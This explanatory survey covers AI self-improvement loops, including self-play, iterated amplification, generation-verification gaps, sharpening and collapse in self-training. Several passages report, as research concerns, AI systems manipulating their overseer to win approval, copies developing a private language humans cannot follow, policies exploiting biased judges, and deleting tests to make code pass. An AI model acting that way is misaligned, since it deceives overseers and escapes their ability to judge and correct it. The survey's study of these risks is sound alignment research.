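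An anchor can supply knowledge that the model doesn't have. Wei and colleagues give the example of a person with only a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of Python but not what programmers have built with it. Documents and repositories contain such knowledge, and they also keep the proposer from endlessly returning to familiar material. A document can also supply the correct answer, so the solver doesn't have to rely on its own majority vote. A set of unsolved problems makes it possible to test whether the generated tasks are useful. SOAR rewards its teacher for measured progress on real problems, whereas the guide only estimates whether a new theorem will help.

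For skills that involve people, human data also determine what counts as success. Wei and colleagues warn that two copies of a model could develop a private language that works well between them but that people can't follow. They advise against using self-play to improve natural language unless the model also continues to train on human text.

The published runs are mostly short, and they measure length in different units:

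| Loop | Outside material | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | None | 5 iterations of 15 solver steps | Peaked after the third, then lost nearly all its gains |
| R-Diverse, 4B and 8B | Models that measure similarity | 5 iterations of 15 solver steps | Still improving |
| Gated Python loop | Interpreter and 32 starting tasks | Up to 700 steps | Stopped improving after about 440 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real repositories | 150 steps, about 2.5 billion tokens | Still improving |
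| Self-guided Lean loop | 3,323 theorems | Over 200 rounds, more than 6 billion tokens | Steady gains, with an estimated ceiling of 67% |

The Lean loop is the strongest evidence that self-play can continue for a long time, but its anchor to unsolved theorems also limits it. The proposer writes new theorems only to help prove the unsolved ones, so it would have none left to write if the solver proved them all and no one added more. Bailey and colleagues also expect a fixed guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which theorems led to a proof of their target.

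## Iterated amplification and the gap it learns from

Self-play with generated tasks needs a way to check answers, such as an interpreter or a proof checker. Many questions have no such check, and some are too large for a person to answer or judge, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification to train a model on questions like these. A person splits each question into parts that the model can already answer, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself.

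### How a question becomes a training example

Let X be the model in training and H the person who supervises it. Amplify(X) stands for H working with several copies of X. Each question goes through five steps:

1. H reads the question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion.
3. H asks further subquestions, up to a fixed number, and can choose each one in light of the earlier answers.
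4. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
5. Supervised training raises the probability that X gives this answer directly, with no subquestions and no help from H.

H might ask about the cost, usefulness and risks of each transit design and then weigh the answers. Weighing them involves value judgments, such as how much money a shorter journey is worth, and X should learn these along with the facts.

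At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the simplest questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by combining X's answers to simple ones, and X learns to copy these new answers too. Each round needs only one layer of subquestions because X has already learned the layers below.

The training signal is the difference between Amplify(X) and X. Suppose a question has 64 possible answers. Averaged over many training examples, the push on the logit for answer y is:

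push = P(Amplify(X) answers y) − P(X answers y)

If Amplify(X) gives the right answer 98% of the time and X guesses it 1.6% of the time, the push on that answer is 0.98 − 0.016, or about 0.96. Once X matches Amplify(X)'s 98%, the push is zero. Successful distillation removes the signal on that question, but it also makes X a better helper, which improves Amplify(X) on harder questions and opens a new gap there. The push is also zero if X and Amplify(X) are wrong in the same way.

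To save H's time, the method trains a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. This imitator, together with X, produces most of the training examples. The imitator needs regular retraining because X's subanswers change as X improves.

### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks whose correct answers they could compute. They replaced H with a hand-written program, the decomposition oracle. The table shows how many times they called it for each task.

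| Task | Question at the largest size | Calls to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable, given 64 definitions that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k repeats of the same shuffle of 64 elements? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
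| Union find | What is the label of the group that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |

Facts enter the system through primitive questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an element. The oracle gets correct answers to these without asking X.

X learned all five tasks nearly as accurately as a model trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question but needed no correct answers, while the supervised model needed tens of millions. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explains that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

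For permutation powering, the team also measured accuracy at each depth, meaning the number of layers of subquestions a problem needs. X was always less accurate than Amplify(X) at the same depth, as expected of a model that learns by imitation. Amplify(X) was slightly less accurate than X at the previous depth, because it needs several correct subanswers at once. Squaring or cubing a shuffle needs no help from X, so Amplify(X) soon got those questions right almost every time.

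The team raised the maximum problem size from 8 to 64, increasing it whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data, excluding those where the oracle had given up. Half of the problems were of the current maximum size, and most of the rest were smaller. Accuracy on the largest problems dropped after each increase and then recovered.

The answers in the training data came from Amplify(X), so the 85% rule measured how far the gap between X and Amplify(X) had closed, not how often X was right. The rule therefore introduced harder questions just as the signal on the existing ones was becoming weak, much later than curricula that select tasks with a success rate near one half. Christiano and colleagues point out that supervised learning on the correct answers also needed a curriculum to learn these tasks in a reasonable time, so the experiments don't show that amplification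 itself depends on one.

The copies of X that answered subquestions lagged slightly behind the current model because their parameters were a running average over about the last 1,000 batches. Training runs lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches. Early tests suggested that averaging made training more stable without slowing it much. The average served to keep the training target steady, whereas the old checkpoints in T-SPIN and Temporal Self-Rewarding supply weaker answers to learn against.

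### How small errors compound

In permutation powering, the oracle finds where 2k shuffles send an element by querying X twice, first for where k shuffles send it and then for where another k shuffles send the result. Both answers have to be right. If X is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, Amplify(X) is right 0.99², or about 98%, of the time. If X then learns to match Amplify(X) exactly, the next doubling is right 0.98², or about 96%, of the time.

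The next table continues this calculation. The third column shows the result if X also loses 1% of its accuracy in each round of distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, allows for small errors of this kind.

| Doublings | Starting accuracy 99% | 99%, with a loss in each distillation | Starting accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
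| 1 | 98% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 85% | 73% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 72% | 53% | 96.8% |

The experiments went up to 63 shuffles, which is four doublings beyond the questions that need no help from X.

Compounding shrinks the gap because it limits how much X can learn from Amplify(X). After five doublings, a model that imitates Amplify(X) perfectly is right only 72% of the time, yet it gets no training signal. Compounding can also reverse the gap. Suppose X has learned a general method from practice on small powers, and this method gets the largest powers right 80% of the time. Amplify(X) is right on only 72% of them, so training X to match it would make X worse.

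Real training can do better than this calculation for two reasons. X's error rate on simple questions falls below 1%, because Amplify(X) answers those questions without help from X and keeps supplying correct examples. Reducing the starting error to 0.1% raises accuracy after five doublings from 72% to 97%. X also uses the same parameters at every depth, so what it learns from the accurate shallow examples can carry over to the deep ones.

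Random errors are also hard to imitate. If 72% of the training answers are right and the other 28% are scattered over 63 wrong elements, the right answer is still by far the most common. A model that has learned these probabilities and always gives its most likely answer would be right every time. But if X always confuses the same two elements, Amplify(X) will repeat the confusion and X will learn it.

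Möhn's *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports a follow-up that added deliberate failures to the 2018 system. X became more reliable than the amplified system that supervised it, so distillation can remove errors as well as add them. The evidence is weak because the model was tiny, the tasks were easy, and Möhn attributes some of the other results to mistakes in the set-up.

Amplify(X) could also run X three times on each subquestion and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which more than offsets the doubling of errors at each level. But three copies of the same model often make the same mistake, and open-ended questions may have so many good answers that no two copies agree.

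### Checks within the decomposition

The oracle for shortest paths creates a gap in another way. To find the first step from one point towards another, it queries X for one candidate, then gets a second, which is either another answer from X or a random neighbouring point. It checks whether each candidate is a neighbour. If both are, it queries X for the distance from each to the destination and picks the closer one.

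This improves on X without splitting the question into smaller ones. Suppose that both candidates are neighbours, the comparison is always right, and X's two answers are separate draws. If X suggests a correct step with probability q and a random neighbour is correct with probability r, the gap is:

(1 − q) × (q + r)/2

With r at 0.5, Amplify(X) beats X by 25 points when q is 50%, by 7 points when q is 90% and by 0.7 points when q is 99%. The second candidate helps only when the first is wrong, so the gap shrinks as X improves. This is a small example of the generation-verification gap, the improvement a model gets by filtering its own outputs.

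### Whether many copies do better than one

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that the extra copies need only help "at all". If ten copies do 10% better than one, X can learn that improvement and start the next round from a higher level. If every round added 10%, performance would grow more than tenfold in 25 rounds.

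They compare the copies to a team of people. Organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, and copies of X that train only to solve the problem in front of them should have less of both. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be parallelizable.

The experiments don't test this assumption on real questions. All five tasks have exact decompositions that a programmer can write down, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

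Some tasks may not be divisible. Suppose the task is to write a textbook on general relativity, and each helper works for only one day and has never studied calculus. No helper can understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many helpers who somehow still write correct sentences about it. Creative ideas raise a similar problem, because people often can't explain how they arrived at an idea and so can't break the process into steps for someone else.

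Other tasks can be split up, but the parts are harder to learn than the whole. A network might learn to predict a property of a molecule from examples, while a person who splits the same question into steps may end up asking for a simulation of the molecule's quantum mechanics, which could be much harder for X to learn. The training questions also have to include every kind of subquestion that comes up. In the experiments they did from the start, but for real questions the developer would have to make sure of it.

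Even if the copies help in every round, performance can still level off. If the first round improves performance by 10% and each later round's percentage gain is half the previous one, performance never rises more than about 21% above where it began. The case for very powerful systems therefore needs a stronger assumption than that the copies help. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* states this stronger assumption, which is that some human experts can reach arbitrarily high capabilities by repeating the amplification step.

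The same critique describes how the gap could end up measuring persuasion instead of quality. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops at the first plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. After a few rounds, the copies might be very good at manipulating H, and H would have only those copies to help detect it. This is a thought experiment, but it resembles what happened with the policies that learned to exploit biased judges.

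### What search and the rules supply in Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero trains one function, p, to suggest moves and another, v, to predict who will win. Before each move, it runs a 1,600-step search that uses both functions to explore possible continuations. Training then teaches p to predict the move that the search will choose.

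The search corresponds to Amplify(X), and p to X. If p gives a move a probability of 30% and the search chooses it 60% of the time, training raises the probability p gives that move. A better p makes the next search stronger, which reopens the gap between p and the search. Training converges towards a fixed point, where the search no longer changes p's suggestions.

AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification differ in what keeps the fixed point close to the truth. In Go, the rules determine what each move does and who has won. Even a game between two terrible players has a winner, so v always has correct results to learn from. When a commenter on Christiano's post raised this point, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

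In permutation powering, the primitive questions play the same role as the rules. Their answers are always correct, and they determine the answer for two shuffles, then for four, and so on. A transit system offers little that is comparable, because what counts as a good answer depends on how H splits the question and weighs the parts. OpenAI says that methods like AlphaGo Zero's reinforce an existing signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

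### Distilling a model's own refinements

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop of amplification and distillation that needs no person or answer key. The model solves a maths problem, then solves it again with its previous solution in the prompt, and repeats this ten times. The prompt presents the solution only as a previous attempt, without indicating whether it is correct.

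Suppose each refinement fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a correct one with probability b. Then:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − b) + (1 − old accuracy) × f

If both rates stay constant, accuracy settles at f/(f + b), and refinement helps only a model that starts below that level. This makes the requirement that extra help be useful "at all" measurable. For Qwen3-4B on two competitions from 2026, f was 3.8% and b was 2.0%, and Wu and colleagues estimate the limit at 65.4%. Ten refinements raised accuracy from 53.8% to 63.6%. With constant rates, accuracy would have reached only about 59%, so the early refinements probably fix more than the later ones.

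Extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. When the prompt contained a solution to a different problem, f rose to 14.4%, but b rose to 13.8%, and accuracy fell to 50.6%.

In the distillation step, the teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model. The teacher receives a previous solution that the student doesn't, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student generated. Part of the training improves the first attempt, and part improves the model's ability to refine an attempt.

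Wu and colleagues prove that after n idealized updates of these two kinds, the student's attempt number k is as good as the initial model's attempt number (n + 1) × k. After three updates, for example, the student's first attempt matches the initial model's fourth, and the student's second matches the initial model's eighth. The next table combines this theorem with the constant rates for Qwen3-4B.

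| Idealized updates | First attempt | After ten refinements | Gain from refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 55.7% | 64.5% | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 59.0% | 65.4% | 6.4 points |
| 50 | 64.8% | 65.4% | 0.6 points |

The gain grows at first because training makes each refinement more effective, then vanishes as the first attempt approaches the limit. The problems stay the same, so there are no harder ones to reopen the gap, and the model stops improving while a third of its answers are still wrong.

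The real runs show no sign of the gap closing yet. Wu and colleagues trained three models for 100 updates on the unlabelled problems from each of five competitions. The table gives average accuracy across the five competitions.

| Model | First attempt before training | With refinements | First attempt after training | With refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 50.5% |
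| Qwen3-4B | 55.8% | 64.3% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1% | 66.3% | 64.2% | 72.2% |

Training increased the gain from refining for the smallest model, from 4.9 to 8.5 points, and for the largest, from 6.2 to 8.1. For the 4B model, the gain fell slightly, from 8.6 to 7.7. This resembles the early part of the idealized curve, but the 100 training updates are not equivalent to 100 idealized ones, because the proof assumes that the student matches its target exactly each time, whereas the training made small, clipped adjustments to individual tokens.

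Showing the teacher fresh solutions from the improving model helped keep the gap open on AIME 2026, but not on HMMT 2026. On AIME, refining raised the trained model's accuracy by 10.8 points when the solutions came from the current model, and by 3.6 points when they came from the initial one. On HMMT, the gain was 4.8 points either way, although the model trained with fresh solutions was more accurate both before and after refining.

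The theorem also implies that training can't take the model past the limit of the initial model's refinements, because the teacher never changes. On the two 2026 competitions, which have 63 problems in total, the trained 4B model reached 67.4% after ten refinements. This is two points above the estimated limit, a difference of little more than one problem.

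## How far a self-improvement loop can go

The refinement loop of Wu and colleagues levels off because the model fixes some wrong answers but makes some right ones wrong, and nothing outside the loop corrects it. Any model that grades its own outputs has the same limit, since it can improve only as far as its grades separate the better outputs from the worse ones.

### The generation-verification gap

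Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this limit into a measurable quantity. Take a generator f and a verifier g, which can be the same model with a different prompt. J(f) is the average true score of the generator's answers. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from filtering or reweighting those answers by the verifier's scores:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

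If training then brings the model within an error ε of the filtered answers, its score rises by at least the gap minus ε. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier is.

With right-or-wrong answers, the definition reduces to a short formula. Let p be the generator's success rate, and suppose the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones:

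gap = p(1 − p) × (a − b) / (share of all answers accepted)

The reward variance p(1 − p) therefore limits self-grading too. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the factor a − b measures verifier quality and determines the direction of training. The next table uses a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table's last column, the relative gap, is the gain divided by the distance to a perfect score.

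| Accuracy before filtering | After filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 points | 17% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 64% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 66% |

The verifier may not keep these acceptance rates after the first round, because the wrong answers that survive are the ones it accepted. If it did keep them, each round would triple the odds of a right answer, and the loop could get arbitrarily close to perfection. But if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it accepts everything in the second round and the gap is zero. More rounds help only if its verdicts vary or if training also improves its judgment.

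### The gap over rounds and across model sizes

Song and colleagues measured the gap on maths problems, using 128 answers per question from models in several families. When they repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, because the loop had removed some rare right answers along with the wrong ones.

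Larger models could improve themselves more. When the model reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every verification method, even though they solved some of the problems.

The gain also depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B was right 41% of the time, but filtering raised its accuracy by less than one point, probably because a model that has not learned a fact can't recognize it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions are easy to check in principle, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Models of 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing.

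Training the verifier can widen the gap. A model can often find the fault in an attempt when it sees a reference solution, so Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train the same model to give that criticism without the solution. After 20 rounds of revising its answers to hard maths problems, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained copy as the verifier. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. The size of the gap therefore depends on what a model has learned about checking as well as on its general ability, though here the model learned to check from reference solutions.

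### Sharpening what the model already favours

The usual explanation for why closed loops stall is the sharpening hypothesis, which Huang and others proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, self-training makes a model more confident in answers it already rates highly but gives it no new ones.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three answers to a question, and each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. After two rounds they are about 87%, 11% and 2%. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 87% if the first answer is right, but fallen from 30% to 11% if the second is. An answer that started with zero probability stays at zero, because squaring and rescaling don't change it.

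The account rests on four assumptions:

- Every grade comes from the model.
- The model already gives a good answer a reasonable probability.
- The model's own score ranks that answer above the common wrong ones.
- Training on one question does not help with others.

Without the second and third, the loop doesn't improve the model at all. The first and fourth limit the loop to sharpening, but the fourth is doubtful because a language model uses the same parameters for every question.

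### Self-graded and answer-checked training on logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how close self-grading comes to training with an answer key. The model had to work out which islanders in a puzzle always tell the truth and which always lie, a task that gets harder as the number of islanders grows. It wrote several solutions and judged each one repeatedly. DPO then trained the model on pairs, each containing one solution it had confidently accepted and one it had confidently rejected. In the comparison runs, the solutions were labelled using an answer key instead.

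The table gives Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people. The first stage used puzzles with two or three people, and the second used puzzles with four or five.

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.0% |
| Self-graded | None | 40.7% |
| Answer key | None | 46.6% |
| Self-graded | Self-graded | 44.8% |
| Answer key | Self-graded | 48.0% |
| Self-graded | Answer key | 53.3% |
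| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3% |

The model scored 5.9 points lower with self-grading than with the answer key after one stage, and 8.5 points lower after two. These figures slightly understate the gap, since each uses the best self-grading result from several settings of the judge's strictness. But when only the first stage was self-graded and an answer key was used afterward, the model reached the same final score as it did with the answer key throughout.

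Results differed by model size. The one-billion-parameter Gemma rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, compared with 12.5% with the answer key. The 12-billion-parameter version reached 52.8% when it also criticized and revised its solutions, close to the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. However, the answer-key run did not include revision, and adding it might have widened the gap.

Self-grading raised the success rate on a single attempt but left the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts largely unchanged, as sharpening predicts. The gains were smaller on a general collection of reasoning problems, many of which have no answer a program can check. With that collection, Gemma 3 4B improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500.

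### Objections to the sharpening account

Some learning carries over between questions. After one self-graded stage on puzzles with two or three people, Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% of those with six to eight people, up from 10.3%. Easy puzzles that the model can grade reliably may teach a skill it needs for harder ones. However, Qi and colleagues found this transfer limited. The success rate over 32 attempts did not change, which suggests that most of the improvement was in consistency.

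A closed loop cannot discover who won yesterday's election, because nothing in the model depends on the result, but it can work out consequences of what the model already knows. A model that multiplies small numbers reliably could compute large products step by step and then learn to produce them directly, which is iterated amplification on a small scale. The products would be new to the model in practice, although they follow from rules it already had. "Sharpening" therefore describes loops that only rerank whole answers better than it describes loops that use extra computation to construct new ones.

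Wu and Raghunathan found evidence that a plateau can come from the training method rather than the model. They trained Qwen3-8B by ordinary reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. They then let it revise each answer in response to a verifier's criticism and rewarded it if the final revision was correct. Its unaided first attempts improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training produced no improvement. Most of the gain remained when the model criticized itself and never saw a reference solution. But the reward still used an answer key, so the result doesn't show that a closed loop could do the same.

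### Rise and collapse

An outside check does not guarantee steady progress either. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming, using a program that ran the model's code and rewarded correct solutions. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was one run, but shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall.

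A penalty for moving away from the reference policy did not help. In three successive runs of 50 steps, the model finished at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty. Lin attributes the worse result to the reference, which in the later runs was the damaged model left by the previous run. Individual scores are noisy, however, and the checkpoint from step 50 scored 81% in the original run but 63% at the start of another.

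Lin's basic algorithm, REINFORCE, did not subtract the average reward of the group. Without that step, updates stay noisy even when nearly every rollout succeeds, which probably contributed to the collapse. GRPO, which does subtract the average, finished a chain of ten short runs at 20.7%, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE. But with either algorithm, the model ended each short run about 17 points below its peak, so the missing subtraction can't be the only cause. Lin attributes the decline to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Carrying the best checkpoint forward and stopping the next run soon after the expected peak raised REINFORCE's final score to 22.2%, over three seeds.

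*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a faster rise and a much milder decline. The student writes a solution to a maths problem. The teacher is the same model with a verified solution in its context, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. After every update, the improved model takes over both roles. A second part of the loss trains the model on shorter rewrites of its own solutions, if the rewrites reach the right answer.

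| Training step | Qwen3-14B, average on four competitions | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6% | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4% | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 20,050 |

The drop from 66% to 65% could be chance, since each score comes from 1,440 answers. The growing length of the answers is a clearer warning sign. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without the shorter rewrites peaked at 60.0% at step 50 and fell to 49.6% by step 200, while its answers grew to nearly 25,000 tokens. The same model trained with them scored 61.9% at step 200.

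Much of the rise came from recovering an ability the models already had. Yin and colleagues trained and tested them with their built-in long reasoning switched off. With it switched on, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%, compared with 66.0% for the trained model with it off. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% with long reasoning on, higher than the trained model's 26.9% with it off. One would expect a jump of 45 points in 30 steps if training mostly brings out existing behaviour.

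Updating the teacher still mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 41.0% with a frozen one. A teacher that improves with the student keeps the comparison useful for longer, but the comparison stays grounded in correct answers because the solutions are verified.

### Closed and open loops

Outside facts entered these last two loops at every step, so neither was closed as this section uses the word. Qi and colleagues' self-graded loop was closed, since the model received only unlabelled puzzles. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues instead call a loop closed if no person reviews it. A fully automatic system with a proof checker meets their definition but not the one used here.

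Outside sources settle different things:

| Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a proof is valid | Which theorems are worth proving |
| Code execution | What a program does on the tested inputs | Whether the tests cover what people need |
| Experiment | Whether a prediction about the world holds | Which experiment to run next |
| Users | Whether people liked a result | Whether they missed a mistake |

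Chen and colleagues rank signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked signals. The proposer-solver loops that collapsed without a strict check on their tasks fit this pattern.

Even in an open loop, the training signal from a fixed set of tasks fades as the policy improves. A right-or-wrong verdict carries one bit of information when the policy succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time, because the verdict is then easy to predict. An open loop lasts longer only if it also includes new tasks whose results are still uncertain. Experiments and users can supply these indefinitely, though more slowly and at greater cost than a program can.

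There is still little evidence that any loop becomes better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 22% evaluated two or more repeats of the whole loop. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared an earlier procedure with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Without that comparison, a better final model may result from more rounds of an unchanged procedure.

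### Why pretraining can accelerate while loops stall

These plateaus coincide with signs of faster progress elsewhere. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

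The two findings concern different training signals, since a model in pretraining learns from an outside corpus rather than from differences between its own outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. A stall in reinforcement learning would therefore leave OpenAI's curve unchanged.

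Each point on the curve is also a separate model rather than a stage in one policy's training, and developers can change the data, the methods and the amount of computation between models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated from small-scale tests that the better data behind public models between 2019 and 2025 made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Pretraining in this period was therefore a very open loop, with people bringing in and selecting new material for each model.

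Ordinary research may also explain the recent acceleration. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed a long-standing problem with scaling pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. This explanation is informed guesswork, but it doesn't require the models to have improved themselves.

The faster fall in loss also does not translate directly into ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two model capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no comparable break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

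Reinforcement learning also remains productive where its signal has not run out. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining and reinforcement learning can also help each other. If Song and colleagues' trend holds for current models, a better pretrained model starts with a larger relative gap, so a loop that had run out of signal on the old model could start again on the new one.

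Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This would be self-improvement across generations of models. It would have a good outside check, because a program can measure whether a new method lowers the loss on unseen text, without anyone judging whether the resulting model has good values.

### When capability and value signals fade at different rates

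A proof checker is as reliable on hard theorems as on easy ones, so training on harder theorems restores the signal. But a person or model judging honesty or good intentions may become less reliable as situations grow more complex and the policy's faults become subtler. For alignment, this difference may be the most important consequence of fading signals.

Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are acceptable. By the formula for the gap, filtering with a judge that accepts 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones would raise this share by 8.8 points. If the bad answers become so subtle that the judge accepts 80% of them, the gain falls to 1.0 point. A perfect checker would still give the full 10 points. If a developer trains on both kinds of signal, the updates would then come increasingly from the capability checks, and any side effects on the policy's values would go mostly uncorrected.

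Several results suggest this. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger generators, the gap shrank because the stronger models' errors were harder to detect. In Wu and Raghunathan's loops, untrained verifiers gave steadily higher scores while accuracy stayed flat. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a similar self-play study, in which a model's judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs but hidden tests showed no improvement. Verifier errors near saturation and the growth of unwanted traits under repeated DPO would make the imbalance worse. But all the evidence here on fading judgments comes from tasks with known answers, such as maths, so extending it to values is an inference.

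Other results suggest that judges can keep up. An 8-billion-parameter generator reached a final accuracy of 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 27.4% with a trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. That method needs reference solutions, which rarely exist for questions of value. Developers could perhaps create an equivalent by planting known faults in a model's behaviour and training judges to find them. The relative gap also grows with pretraining compute, which suggests that models may become better judges as they become more capable.

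Capabilities and values also overlap in how they can be checked. Many capabilities, such as choosing a worthwhile research question, have no mechanical check, while a program can detect some bad behaviour, such as deleting a test to make code pass. Lin's coding model collapsed under a mechanical check, so the capability signal can fail first. A fading value signal is harmless if the policy already behaves well and other training doesn't change that behaviour, but it is dangerous if the judge no longer detects faults that remain.

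Pachocki's proposal for pacing AI development would address the imbalance by slowing capability progress. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit to limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, despite its alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and so move faster once they passed the milestone.
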